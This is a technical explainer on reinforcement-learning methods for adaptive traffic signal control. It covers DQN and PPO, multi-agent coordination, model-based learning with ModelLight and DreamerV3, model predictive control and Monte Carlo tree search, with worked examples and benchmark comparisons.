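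With experience replay, the agent saves its transitions and trains on random samples of them. Consecutive transitions at a signal are very similar because an hour of the evening peak consists almost entirely of long queues. A network that trained on them in order would fit the peak and lose what it had learned about the night. The controller in *Adaptive traffic signal control optimization using a novel road partition* (2026), for example, keeps 10,000 transitions and draws 64 at a time. Replay also reduces the amount of data the agent needs. An agent that drew 64 transitions after every decision would use each one 64 times on average before discarding it. Q-learning can reuse old transitions because it is off-policy, meaning that it can learn the value of the best policy from actions that a different policy chose.

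The other device is the target network, the older copy θ⁻. Correcting a network's value for 24 queued cars also changes its value for 23, which would not happen in a table. Since 23 cars may well be the next state, each correction also shifts the target used to train the network, and errors can then compound. Updating the copy only at intervals keeps the target steady between updates.

### Policy gradients and PPO

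Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy is a network that gives each action a probability, and training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. Most current versions are actor-critic methods: the actor is the policy, and the critic is a second network that estimates V(s), the expected return from state s. The gap between outcome and expectation is the advantage,

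Adv = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose the critic values state A at −60 and state B at −50. The agent switches the signal in A, receives a reward of −6, and moves to B. With γ = 0.9, the advantage is −6 − 45 + 60 = 9. Switching went better than expected, so the actor should switch more often in state A.

How much more often is the difficult part. A large step after one lucky outcome could leave the agent switching nearly every time, and it would then collect almost no evidence about keeping the phase. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits the step. It compares the new probability of the action with the old one, ρ = new/old, and maximises

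min(ρ × Adv, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Adv)

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If the actor used to switch half the time and ε is 0.2, raising the probability beyond 60% brings no further gain in that round of training. With Alsaqabi's ε of 0.1, the limit would be 55%. A test by Su and Deng suggests that limiting updates this way is worthwhile. A2C, an actor-critic method without the clip, failed to converge in two of five training runs in their LightSim simulator, although it converged in all five in SUMO.

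PPO explores by sampling actions from the policy's probabilities, and designers usually add a small bonus for keeping those probabilities spread out. Standard PPO needs data from the current policy, or one very close to it. Alsaqabi's agent collected a batch of 2,048 decisions, trained on it ten times and then collected a new one. It used about 244 batches in all.

### Which method to choose

The choice between DQN and PPO usually depends on the type of action. A DQN compares the values of all the available actions, which is easy with two or eight phases. If the agent sets the length of the green, as Alsaqabi's does, an engineer using DQN would have to divide the range from 15 to 60 seconds into 46 one-second options, whereas PPO can choose a duration directly. DQN also reuses old transitions, which helps when the simulator is slow, while PPO works well with many copies of a simulator running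 at once.

Benchmark results are mixed on whether DQN or PPO performs better. Su and Deng trained both on one intersection for 100,000 decisions of five seconds each, with five random seeds. Both converged within 60,000 decisions, or about 83 hours of traffic. DQN averaged a reward of −5.23 per step and PPO −6.89, against −13.94 for a fixed-time plan. In a second experiment on the same intersection with the same type of reward, however, PPO ranked above DQN in both LightSim and SUMO. On a grid of 16 intersections, PPO did better in LightSim and DQN in SUMO. Su and Deng attribute that reversal to differences in how the two simulators define observations and rewards, so a published ranking may not hold in a different setup.

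Training on realistic intersections takes considerably longer. After 500,000 training decisions, vehicles spent an average of 27.2 seconds stopped under Alsaqabi's PPO controller, compared with 41.5 seconds under actuated control. This 34% improvement may be partly due to a weak baseline. The actuated controller set each green to 15 seconds plus 0.9 seconds for every halted car, up to 60 seconds, and unlike a normal actuated signal, it did not end the green early when no cars remained.

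*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* compared a PPO controller with a stronger baseline, a fully actuated signal whose timings the researchers had optimised for the same demand. The agent chose among eight pairs of compatible phases, the standard arrangement in US signal cabinets. Its reward levelled off after about 500 simulated hours when it trained on one demand pattern, and after about 1,250 hours, or 52 days of continuous traffic, when it trained on three. The researchers continued training to 5,000 hours without significant improvement, using several computers to make this practical. On a pattern that both the one-pattern and three-pattern agents had trained on, average delay was 11–32% lower than under actuated control, depending on the traffic movement. The intersection was hypothetical and its drivers followed SUMO's default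 settings, so the result is good evidence about the learning method but weaker evidence about how it would perform on any particular street.

### Why several learners disturb one another

A single agent that chose a phase for every signal in a city would have far too many combinations to consider. The simplest alternative is to give each intersection its own agent, with its own sensors and reward, and let each one learn independently.

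Each agent then treats the others as part of the traffic, which keeps changing as they learn. Suppose 10 cars are waiting in a platoon at an upstream signal, whose agent releases them 80% of the time. The downstream agent can expect 8 cars on average, and learns to hold its green for them. Later the upstream agent finds a better policy and releases the platoon only 20% of the time. The downstream agent observes the same state and takes the same action, but can now expect only 2 cars, so its green is mostly wasted. The environment is non-stationary because the transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) that the downstream agent is implicitly learning have changed. When the downstream agent adapts, it changes the traffic for its neighbours too. Replay makes this worse, because the stored transitions describe how the neighbours used to behave.

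The usual proof that Q-learning converges assumes fixed transition probabilities, so it doesn't cover several signal agents learning independently at once. *Convergence of Multiagent Learning Systems for Traffic control* (Sen and Bhatnagar, 2025) extends the single-agent argument to prove that one learning algorithm for independent signal agents does converge under certain conditions. Even when agents converge, they can settle on policies that clear their own queues but make their neighbours' queues worse.

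Independent learning scales to large networks. Li and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues with 2,510 signals in Manhattan. Each agent's reward was based on pressure, which gives the agent some incentive to account for neighbouring signals.

### Shared parameters and shared training

Many designs use one network for all intersections. The network chooses each signal's action from that signal's own observations, but experience from every signal trains the same weights, so 16 signals produce 16 training transitions per step. Abdulhai and colleagues warned in 2003 that sharing would speed up training but might make the estimates oscillate where intersections had dissimilar road lengths or side streets, and they gave each agent its own tables.

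Neural networks can handle some of this variety if the input describes it. *CROSS* (2026) uses a PPO controller whose actor and critic are shared across intersections, and pads every intersection's data to 36 traffic movements and eight phases. Su and Deng did something similar with a shared DQN on their 16-signal grid, where corner, edge and centre intersections have different numbers of inputs. Its average score per step was −233, against −1,238 for fixed-time control and −1,410 for max-pressure. But in another test on the same grid, with shorter episodes, fixed-time control scored −182. The large margin in the first test probably arose because the roads had jammed under the conventional controllers, so it is a poor guide to the usual benefit.

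Agents that share a network may still not cooperate, because each may be maximising its own reward. One remedy is a team reward, as in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (2025), where nine intersections share a policy and train on the sum of their local rewards. No agent gains by pushing its queue onto another, but each has to learn the effect of its own decisions from a total that the other eight also influence.

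The critic is only needed during training, so it can help by using information that the actor will not have on the street. In *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026), all intersections share an actor that uses local observations, while a central critic also receives summary data from the whole network. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution. *A Semi Centralized Training Decentralized Execution Architecture* (2025) applies the idea by region. The signals in a region pool their experience in one replay buffer and train one set of weights. Each signal then runs alone, with no messages between regions.

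### Messages between neighbours

Agents can also exchange information while they run. A neighbour's queue and current phase indicate what traffic is about to arrive. Li and colleagues describe MA2C, a method in which each agent also receives its neighbours' current policies. This addresses non-stationarity directly, because a change in a neighbour's behaviour becomes part of the agent's state instead of an unexplained change in the traffic.

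More messages give the agent more input to learn from, but most of it is irrelevant at any given moment. *CoordLight* (Zhang, Goel and colleagues, 2026) uses attention, which computes a weight for each neighbour from the current traffic and averages the neighbours' data with those weights. A neighbour about to release a long platoon can get a higher weight than one with an empty road. During training, the critic also receives the actions the neighbours have just chosen, so it can separate their effect from that of the agent's own action.

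Zhang and colleagues tested this controller on simulated networks from three cities. Their baselines include MPLight, which builds pressure into its state and reward; CoLight, an earlier design with attention; and SocialLight, in which each agent estimates its own contribution to traffic in its neighbourhood. The table gives average travel times in seconds for four of the seven sets of traffic:

| Controller | Jinan, 12 signals | Hangzhou, 16 signals | New York, 196 signals | New York, heavier traffic |
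|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | 346 | 359 | 1,507 | 1,660 |
| Max-pressure | 274 | 349 | 1,180 | 1,536 |
| MPLight | 301 | 282 | 1,168 | 1,597 |
| CoLight | 276 | 297 | 1,222 | 1,476 |
| SocialLight | 218 | 289 | 772 | 1,107 |
| CoordLight | 199 | 251 | 748 | 1,039 |

Unlike MPLight and CoLight, SocialLight and CoordLight reliably beat max-pressure, and by a wide margin in New York. Messages are only part of the reason, since CoordLight also has a richer state, which includes the distance from the end of the queue to the first moving car. Zhang and colleagues found that SocialLight improved when they gave it the same state.

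Such results took a lot of training. To compare state definitions on the Hangzhou network, Zhang and colleagues trained each version for 10,000 one-hour episodes. With a decision every five seconds, that is 7.2 million decisions per signal, or more than a year of continuous traffic. They also trained a separate policy for each city and level of demand.

The signal timings are a more serious limitation. Each phase change has only 2 seconds of yellow and no all-red, and the new phase can end after 3 seconds of green. On a 30 mph road, the yellow and red clearance would take up nearly all of those five seconds. All the controllers in the table ran under the same rules, so the comparison is fair, but nobody could run these policies on a street without retraining them under realistic limits.

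Information from beyond the adjacent intersections can also be useful. The US Department of Transportation's *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026) summarises a test on 12 simulated signals along Sheppard Avenue. The controller considered congestion up to three intersections upstream, giving less weight to more distant roads. Vehicles spent 1,878 hours in the network in total, compared with 2,303 under the city's plan.

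### One agent for a region

Li and colleagues reject the multi-agent approach. They argue that drones have to coordinate because each has its own view and controls, whereas a city's signals already report to one control centre that can monitor every road. With a single agent, no other learners disturb the training, and there is no need to exchange messages.

However, their agent adjusts only one intersection at a time, so it responds slowly. In an earlier version by Li, Niu and colleagues (2025), the agent controls 25 intersections and acts every 25 seconds, moving one signal's split by 3 seconds. If it adjusted all the signals equally often, it would reach each one about once every ten minutes. Raising a single split from 50 seconds to its maximum of 70 takes seven actions, or nearly three minutes, and the other 24 splits cannot change during that time. That may be fast enough to follow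 rush-hour traffic as it builds, but not to respond to a single platoon. A central agent also depends on data from the whole region, so a communications failure could affect every signal at once.

Training took up to 48 hours on one workstation, even with a simplified simulation that runs nearly 100 times faster than SUMO's usual vehicle-by-vehicle mode. Both versions use DreamerV3, a model-based learner, because model-free methods would have needed far more interaction with the simulator.

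## Learning a model of the intersection and training on its predictions

Model-free agents need so much traffic partly because each transition corrects only the estimate for the state and action it came from, and perhaps for a few similar ones. A model-based learner uses the same transitions to estimate how the intersection behaves. It can then calculate the long-run effect of each action without waiting for more traffic, although any errors in its estimates carry over into the results.

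### Counting what cars do

The simplest learned model is a table of counts. The agent records how often it has taken action a in state s, written C(s, a), and how often this led to each next state, C(s, a, s′). The estimated transition probability is

T̂(s′ | s, a) = C(s, a, s′) / C(s, a)

and the estimated reward is the average reward observed on that transition. If the agent has switched the signal 40 times in some state and the long queue moved on 30 of those occasions, the estimated probability of movement is 0.75. The agent puts these estimates into the Bellman equation and solves it by dynamic programming, which means applying the equation to every state repeatedly until the values settle.

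A table indexed by queue lengths would be far too large, and most of its counts would stay at zero. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Light Control* (Wiering, 2000) avoided this problem by estimating values for individual cars, and *Intelligent Traffic Light Control* (Wiering, van Veenen and colleagues, 2004) tested a revised version. The state is one car's signal, approach, place in the queue and destination. From any state, the car can only stay put, move up or cross into one of a few lanes, so the table stays small. Every waiting car also adds to the counts at every time step.

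A car receives a penalty of 1 for each time step it stands still. For each position, the program estimates how long a car there will wait during the rest of its trip if its light is now red, and how long if it is green. The difference is the car's gain from a green light. The controller adds up the gains of all the queued cars that each phase would serve and gives green to the phase with the largest total.

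Suppose a car is at the front of the last queue on its trip, so it will not wait again once it crosses. Its light is green half the time, and the discount γ is 0.9. Its expected wait V, before the colour of the light is known, satisfies V = 0.5 × (1 + 0.9V), so V = 0.91. The wait is 1 + 0.9 × 0.91 = 1.82 if the light is red and 0 if it is green, so the gain from a green light is 1.82. On an approach that has green only one step in ten, the same calculation gives a gain of 5.26, so a car there has nearly three times the vote.

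Wiering and colleagues conclude that their controller never leaves one vehicle waiting forever, however crowded the other road is. This holds without discounting, because the expected wait at a permanent red light is infinite. But their experiments used γ = 0.9, which caps any car's expected discounted wait at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so a long enough queue on the other road could still keep a lone car waiting indefinitely.

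They tested the controller in their own simulator, Green Light District, with traffic close to the point where the network would jam. The table gives the average wait per trip, in time steps, near the end of ten long runs:

| Controller | Grid with 15 signals | City ring road |
|---|---|---|
| Counted model | 7.40 | 2.68 |
| Counted model without destinations | 7.14 | 2.67 |
| Counted model that also routes drivers | 6.46 | 2.82 |
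| Best rule without learning | 8.46 | 3.57 |
| Green to the phase that moves most cars | 9.27 | 4.23 |
| Green to the fullest road | 9.46 | 4.75 |

The count-based model reduced waiting by 13% on the grid and 25% on the ring road, compared with the best rule that did not learn. On the grid, a larger gain came from using the same estimates to send drivers along the route with the shortest expected wait. On the ring road, this routing made waits slightly longer, perhaps because everyone making the same trip took the same road. Knowing drivers' destinations did not improve signal control, so drivers would not need to report them for that purpose.

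These results are weak evidence of how the controller would perform on a real street. The simulated cars reach full speed instantly, so a change of phase loses less green time than it would with real cars. Wiering and colleagues also did not compare their controller with any other adaptive one.

### Three transitions, solved with a model

A counted model gets much more out of the three transitions that the Q-learning agent observed in the previous section. In state A, where the longer queue faces red, keeping the phase brought −8 and left the agent in A, while switching brought −6 and led to B. In B, where that queue has green, keeping the phase brought −2 and left the agent in B. The agent has tried each of these actions once, so each estimated probability is 1. If it plans only over actions it has tried, the Bellman equation gives

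V(B) = −2 + 0.9 × V(B) = −20

Q(A, switch) = −6 + 0.9 × (−20) = −24

Q(A, keep) = −8 + 0.9 × (−24) = −29.6

After the same three transitions, the Q-learning estimates were −1, −3 and −4. At a learning rate of 0.5, Q-learning would need to keep the phase in B 59 times before its estimate came within 1 of −20, while the model-based agent needs one visit and a few lines of arithmetic.

The planner has no estimate for switching in B, which the agent has never tried. Leaving that action out avoids the error caused by Q-learning's starting value of 0, but the agent still has to explore to find out what the action does. A single trial that brings a reward of −9 and leads back to A would give the action a value of −9 + 0.9 × (−24) = −30.6, which is worse than −20.

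Experience replay can do much of this without a model. An agent that repeatedly replayed the three stored transitions and ignored the untried action would arrive at the same values, because the transitions contain the same information as the counts. A learned model can offer more than replay only when it predicts what would happen in situations the agent has not recorded. A neural network can make such predictions, but the agent has no recorded transitions to check them against.

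Even a recorded transition can mislead. Suppose the road beyond the intersection is often full, so that half of all switches fail to move the long queue and leave the agent in A. The one switch it observed happened to work. The true value of A is then

V(A) = −6 + 0.9 × (0.5 × V(A) + 0.5 × (−20)) = −27.3

and not −24. This error does no harm as long as the only alternative is to keep the phase, which is worth −32.5. But suppose the agent could also serve a left turn first, for a total return of −26. The model would rank switching higher, at −24, and the agent would end up with −27.3. An error in the model matters when it changes which action comes out on top.

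### Dyna and ModelLight

Dyna, a method that Sutton proposed in 1990, combines model-free updates with a learned model. After each real transition, the agent updates its values as in Q-learning, adds the transition to its model and then makes further updates using transitions that the model predicts. In a maze described in *Reinforcement Learning* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996), Dyna needed 62,000 steps of experience to find the best policy, compared with 531,000 for Q-learning, but it made about six times as many updates. The extra updates are worthwhile at an intersection because each one takes almost no computation, while each step of experience delays drivers.

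In *ModelLight*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2021) used neural networks to apply this kind of training to traffic signals. Their model is an LSTM, a network with a memory that suits time series. It takes the signal phase and the number of vehicles waiting in each lane, and predicts the next queues and the reward. A DQN-type agent then trains on both recorded and predicted transitions.

ModelLight was compared with MetaLight, a model-free method by Zang and colleagues. MetaLight uses meta-learning, in which the agent practises on many intersections to find starting weights that need only brief adjustment at a new one. ModelLight adds the learned models to this process. In each training round, the agent controls two of 20 training intersections for an hour each, making a decision every 10 seconds. The program fits the models to the recorded transitions, generates an equal number of predicted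 transitions and trains the agent on both. Ten rounds use 20 hours of traffic and 100 rounds use 200 hours.

Each agent then had one hour to adapt to a new intersection. These are the average travel times in seconds for seven of the twelve tests, where "new phases" means that the agent had not practised with that set of phases:

| Test | MetaLight, 10 rounds | ModelLight, 10 rounds | MetaLight, 100 rounds | ModelLight, 100 rounds |
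|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou, four phases | 107 | 85 | 88 | 80 |
| Hangzhou, six phases | 267 | 159 | 123 | 129 |
| Hangzhou, eight phases | 228 | 101 | 98 | 95 |
| Los Angeles | 201 | 98 | 116 | 86 |
| Atlanta | 369 | 207 | 249 | 221 |
| Atlanta, new phases | 782 | 470 | 456 | 449 |
| Jinan, new phases | 390 | 230 | 180 | 146 |

ModelLight with ten rounds beat MetaLight with 100 in eight of the twelve tests. In two of the other four, its travel times were only about 3% longer, but they were 29% longer in the six-phase Hangzhou test and 28% longer in Jinan with new phases. The learned models helped most when data were scarce. When both methods had ten rounds, ModelLight won every test by a wide margin. When both had 100, it still won eleven, but usually by much less. With eight phases in Hangzhou, for example, its advantage shrank from 56% to 3%.

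The reported averages slightly overstate the improvement. Huang and colleagues give an average improvement of 5.7% over the best competing method in Hangzhou, but they count the one case there where their method did worse as zero. Including that loss, the average is 4.9%.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the models' predictions. ModelLight trains on predicted transitions as well as recorded ones, so it makes more updates per hour of traffic. In a fairer test, MetaLight would have made as many updates by replaying its recorded transitions, but Huang and colleagues report no such comparison.

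In ModelLight's tests, the full set of models did 14–20% better on average than a single model. The paper calls the set an ensemble, which usually means several models of the same environment whose errors partly cancel. In ModelLight, however, each model describes a different training intersection, so the result may only mean that one network could not represent 20 intersections with different traffic and phases. An LSTM also worked better than a Gaussian process or a network without memory.

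All the "real" transitions came from CityFlow, a traffic simulator. Simulated drivers follow fixed rules and are probably easier to predict than human drivers, so a model of a real intersection might need more than 20 hours of data or make larger errors.

Wiering used model-based reinforcement learning for traffic signals 21 years before ModelLight, which Huang and colleagues describe as, to their knowledge, the first such use. ModelLight's distinctive contribution is to combine learned neural models with meta-learning.

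### How errors build up

To predict more than one step ahead, a program feeds each prediction back into the model as the next state, so small errors accumulate. Suppose a model lets 0.1 cars too many leave in each 10-second step. If the queue never clears, the prediction is off by 3.6 cars after six minutes and by 36 after an hour. In light traffic, the real and predicted queues both empty regularly, which removes the error, so congestion is harder for a learned model to predict.

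If the reward is minus the queue length and each step adds an error e, the error in the discounted return is

Σ γᵗ × t × e = γe / (1 − γ)²

For e = 0.1, this comes to 9 at γ = 0.9 and 3,980 at γ = 0.995, the discount in Alsaqabi's Kuwait controller. An agent that plans far ahead therefore needs a much more accurate model. At γ = 0.995, the accumulated error would be about as large as the penalty the agent is trying to estimate, which is 4,000 for a permanent queue of 20 cars.

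Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove a general version of this result. The error in the return is at most

ε_rew / (1 − γ) + ε_dyn × γL_r(1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))]

where ε_rew and ε_dyn are the largest one-step errors in the predicted reward and state. The constants L_f, L_r and L_π limit how much a small change in the state can alter the next state, the reward and the action. An uncleared queue under a fixed signal plan has L_f = L_r = 1 and L_π = 0, which gives the formula above for the error from the predicted states.

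The bound held in all 525 numerical tests but was usually far too loose, by a median factor of about 65. It also requires γL_f(1 + L_π) to be below 1. A signal that changes phase when one more car arrives reacts too abruptly to meet that condition, so the bound can't certify a typical signal policy, though it does explain why errors grow.

The usual remedy is to keep rollouts short, start each one from a recorded state, and use the value function to account for what happens after the rollout ends. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner et al., 2019) tested this on simulated robots. Single-step rollouts were surprisingly hard to beat. The model was accurate enough for 200 steps, but shorter rollouts trained better policies, and at 500 steps the predictions were too poor to be useful. ModelLight restarts its rollouts every 36 steps, or six minutes. A limit of 120 steps worked about as well, 10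 was slightly worse, and 360 was worst.

Short rollouts allow heavy use of predicted data. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), predicted transitions often outnumber real ones by 5 to 20 times once the model is good enough, but real ones are still needed to keep the policy from drifting with the model's bias. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a newer variant that adjusts the length of each rollout to the model's uncertainty.

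### Latent world models

ModelLight predicts queue lengths directly, whereas a latent world model compresses its observations into a smaller set of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts future latent states. DreamerV3, the best-known recent design, uses an encoder to turn each observation into a compact code. A recurrent network combines that code with a memory of past observations and actions to predict the next code. Other parts of the model predict the reward and whether the episode continues, and reconstruct the original observation so that the code keeps the important details. An actor and a critic then train entirely on sequences of predicted latent states.

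The memory is useful because queue lengths alone are not quite Markov. For example, it can retain that a platoon has just left the upstream signal. But an engineer can't check a latent state against a detector reading as easily as a predicted queue. Detecting when the predicted traffic departs from reality remains an open problem, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026).

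Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Image-based traffic signal control via world models*, built a traffic model inspired by DreamerV2, using images of vehicle positions. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DreamerV3 for Traffic Signal Control*, applied DreamerV3 to a simulated road with several signals. Once per 100-second signal cycle, their agent can move the split at each intersection by 2 seconds in either direction. Moving a split from its initial 50 seconds to the limit of 70 takes ten decisions, or nearly 17 minutes, so this agent also responds slowly.

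The trained agent greatly reduced queues, some of which had exceeded 100 vehicles, but the study compared it only with signals that stayed at their initial 50-second split. In one of the two scenarios, most traffic travelled from west to east, so an engineer would have given that direction more green from the start. The agent's reward in that scenario ignored queues in the opposite direction, and the published results omit them. Because the study did not compare the agent with actuated control, max-pressure or a model-free learner, it can't show that the world model was an advantage.

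Li and colleagues examine how training depends on the training ratio, the number of replayed steps per new step in the simulator. DreamerV3's developers had found that a higher ratio greatly reduces the data an agent needs, but Li and colleagues found no evidence that it made training converge faster. However, their charts plot performance against hours of computing, not simulated traffic. A higher ratio means more computation per simulated step, so an agent could need less traffic and still take just as long to train. Larger networks did converge somewhat sooner, after a little over two hours instead of about three.

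In a follow-up study of a whole region, *Robust Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Regional Traffic Signal Control Under Demand Fluctuations*, Li, Niu and Yu (2025) report that higher ratios did lead to high rewards sooner. They trained the agent on one demand pattern and tested it with random changes of 10%, 20% and 30%, but again compared it only with unadjusted signals. They chose DreamerV3 after trying PPO and other algorithms, but don't give results for those, which would have shown directly whether the model reduced the amount of training data needed.

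### A comparison on equal data

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Under Observation Mismatch for Traffic Signal Control*, come closer to answering that question. Their controller, AMM, learns how traffic develops in two simulated networks and adapts to a third, where the sensors provide different data. A separate adapter for each network converts the sensor data into a common format, so that one model of traffic can serve all three. AMM uses the model to compare possible phases as it runs instead of training a policy on predictions. All learning methods could use at most 60 hours of traffic from the new network. The table shows average travel times in seconds:

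| Controller | Hangzhou, 16 signals | Manhattan, 48 signals | Manhattan, 196 signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pressure | 303 | 250 | 564 |
| CoLight | 690 | 854 | 829 |
| MetaLight | 320 | 290 | 558 |
| AMM | 278 | 168 | 539 |
| AMM without a separate adapter | 372 | 197 | 704 |

Most model-free methods did badly with so little data. CoLight beat max-pressure in Hangzhou in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, but here its travel time was more than twice that of max-pressure. MetaLight roughly matched max-pressure on two of the three networks, and AMM beat both methods on all three.

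In addition to the 60 hours of traffic, however, AMM trained on the other two networks, and its adapter learned from exact vehicle positions that only a simulator can supply. Without the adapter, it did worse than MetaLight on two of the three networks. The choice of training network also mattered, and one from another part of the same city did not guarantee a suitable model. On the largest network, a version first trained only on the smaller Manhattan network reached 606 seconds after adapting, worse than max-pressure, while a version first trained on Hangzhou reached 552.

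### When a learned model saves data

A learned model is most useful when new experience is hard to collect, as it is on a real street. A simulator can already generate as much experience as the agent needs, using only computing time, and a model trained on simulated traffic copies the simulator's mistakes, such as a wrong gap between departing cars. The model can still speed up training if it runs faster than the simulator, but this advantage is smaller when the simulator is fast, like the simplified version of SUMO that the DreamerV3 studies used.

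The saving also shrinks as data accumulate. Huang, Wu and colleagues note that with unlimited training, model-free methods generally perform as well or better because model errors do not limit them. ModelLight's lead shrinks between 10 and 100 rounds, which fits this pattern. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) warns that Dyna-style methods have limitations that narrow benchmarks fail to reveal, so good results on other tasks do not guarantee good results at intersections.

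Learned models are particularly weak on rare events. Suppose a blocked exit follows one switch in 200. An agent that has switched 100 times has a 61% chance of never having seen a blocked exit, in which case a model that estimates probabilities from counts would give the event a probability of zero. A model-free agent with the same data has no more information about blocked exits, but a model-based agent then makes thousands of updates that assume they never happen. Neural models have similar trouble with unusual traffic. In *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, for example, Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) found larger errors on lanes affected by incidents. However, Janner and colleagues found that a policy trained on short rollouts performed much the same in their model and in the actual environment, so a policy trained on an imperfect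 model can still work outside it.

When it does, the added delay can quickly exceed the delay avoided during training. In Jinan with new phases, ModelLight used 180 fewer hours of traffic than MetaLight but made each vehicle's trip 50 seconds longer. Suppose training on the street delays drivers by a combined half hour for every hour it runs, as in the earlier example of random exploration. Avoiding 180 hours of training then prevents 90 hours of delay. At 1,000 vehicles an hour, the longer trips add about 14 hours of delay every hour, so they exceed those 90 hours before the end of the first day. Even if training caused ten times as much delay, the longer trips would exceed it within three days.

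An engineer can reduce this risk by using the model to speed up early training and letting the agent keep learning from real transitions. Before relying on the model, the engineer should compare its predictions with recorded traffic it was not trained on. The comparison should cover the full length of the rollouts and include hours when queues did not clear, since average accuracy over a quiet day would hide the errors that matter most. When no new transitions are available to correct the model, the agent can treat unfamiliar predictions pessimistically, as is common when learning from recorded data.

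## Choosing the next phase by looking ahead with a model

ModelLight and the DreamerV3 controllers use their models only to train a policy, but AMM uses its model to compare the possible next phases each time it makes a decision. *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) calls this decision-time planning. It only requires a plan for the agent's current state, while a policy has to provide an action for every state the agent might meet.

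The planner has to plan again at every decision, but it can handle traffic that never occurred in training, provided the model still predicts that traffic correctly. Model errors also have less time to build up. In the earlier example of a queue that never clears, the prediction is off by only 1.2 cars after two minutes, and the next sensor reading then replaces the predicted value.

### Model predictive control

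The basic procedure is model predictive control (MPC). The controller predicts traffic over a fixed period, called the horizon, and looks for the series of actions with the best predicted result (Onur, Dabiri and De Schutter, 2026, *Sharing the Control Authority Between Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*). It applies only the first action, then repeats the calculation at the next step.

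Take the earlier intersection where east–west has green with 2 cars queued while 8 wait north–south. Suppose the model adds 2 cars to the north–south queue and 1 to the east–west queue in every 10-second step. A road with green releases up to 5 cars per step, or 2 in the step when the phase changes. With a horizon of three steps there are eight possible plans, and the controller scores each one by adding up the cars still queued at the end of each step. These are four of the eight:

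| Plan | After 10 s | After 20 s | After 30 s | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, keep, keep | 10 | 12 | 14 | 36 |
| Keep, change, keep | 10 | 11 | 9 | 30 |
| Change, keep, keep | 11 | 9 | 7 | 27 |
| Change, change, keep | 11 | 12 | 12 | 35 |

Changing at once and then holding the new phase is the best of all eight plans. With a horizon of one step, the controller would have kept the old phase, since that would leave 10 cars queued rather than 11. The controller now changes the phase, discards the rest of the plan and measures the queues again 10 seconds later. If a platoon has appeared on the east–west road by then, the next plan can allow for it.

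The horizon has to be long enough to include the benefit of a phase change, but each extra step doubles the number of plans. Two minutes in 5-second steps give 2²⁴ plans, or nearly 17 million, for a single intersection. Minimum green times rule out many of them, and the controller can drop a partial plan when another reaches the same state with less delay. It can also use a short horizon and a value function to estimate what happens afterwards, which brings MPC close to reinforcement learning. *A Critical Review of Traffic Signal Control and A Novel Unified View* (Wang, Abdulhai and Sanner, 2022) proposes a unified view of the two.

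MPC needs no trial and error, and it can include limits on green times in its calculation. Its main weakness is its dependence on the model, and Onur and colleagues warn that performance can drop significantly when the model does not match the traffic.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search samples the more promising plans instead of scoring every possible plan. A US patent application, *Method and System for Traffic Signal Control with a Learned Model* (2022), describes this search for an intersection where each decision either extends the current phase or changes to the next. The root of the tree is the current traffic state, and each branch is an action that leads to a predicted later state.

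The search repeats four steps. It first follows the branches from the root to an unexplored state. Next, it adds the states that could follow. It then estimates the value of a state with rollouts. In each rollout, the model simulates traffic until one full cycle is over, with the signal changing at random times between its minimum and maximum green. Finally, the search uses the resulting queue penalties to update the average return of every action along the path.

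When the search has to choose a branch, it takes the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × √(ln t / N(a))

where Q(a) is the average return of action a so far, N(a) the number of times the search has tried it, t the number of tries for all actions together, and c a constant that controls exploration. Suppose c is 10 and the search has made 20 tries. Extending the phase has averaged −30 over 15 of them, and changing it has averaged −32 over the other 5. The scores are −25.5 and −24.3, so the search tries changing next, because its average is only slightly worse and much less certain.

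In an example from the application, after 20 rounds of search the estimated return was −11 for extending the phase and −82 for changing it, so the controller extended the phase, discarded the tree and started a new one at the next step. A simpler version runs ten random rollouts for each action, without building a tree, and uses the best result as the action's value. This assumes that later decisions will turn out as well as those in the best of the ten rollouts.

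### A learned model of individual cars

Jaggi, Wang and colleagues (2021) used tree search with a learned model in *Microscopic Model-Based RL Approaches for Traffic Signal Control Generalize Better*. They argue that a model-free agent's values depend on both how traffic responds to the signal and how much traffic came from each direction during training. When demand changes, the values are wrong even though drivers behave as before. A "microscopic" model, which predicts the movement of individual cars, should remain valid.

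The patent application appears to describe the same method in more detail. A neural network predicts a car's position and speed one step later from its current position and speed, those of the car in front, the lane's last ten signal states and the controller's action. The program applies this network to every car within 200 metres of the intersection. Because it predicts each car separately, cars can't vanish from the prediction, as they might if a network predicted a whole lane at once. The program can also model an intersection of any layout by combining separate lanes, although this makes lane changes harder to represent.

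The inventors trained the network on a simple SUMO intersection with one lane per approach, where the signal changed at random times. They then tested the controller on a simulated intersection in Suzhou, China, with five phases and green times of 10 to 60 seconds. Half of the 3,384 vehicles an hour were travelling east. Both tree search and simple rollouts slightly outperformed a DQN agent that had trained on this same demand.

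The differences grew when demand changed. With eastbound traffic only, the DQN agent still gave long greens to the north–south road, which had no cars, while the rollout controller gave its long greens almost entirely to eastbound traffic. The DQN agent's results on this test improved early in training, then got worse as it fitted the morning peak more closely. In another test, the inventors shifted demand in stages from heavy northbound and eastbound traffic to heavy southbound and westbound traffic, and the DQN agent fell further behind as demand moved away from its training pattern.

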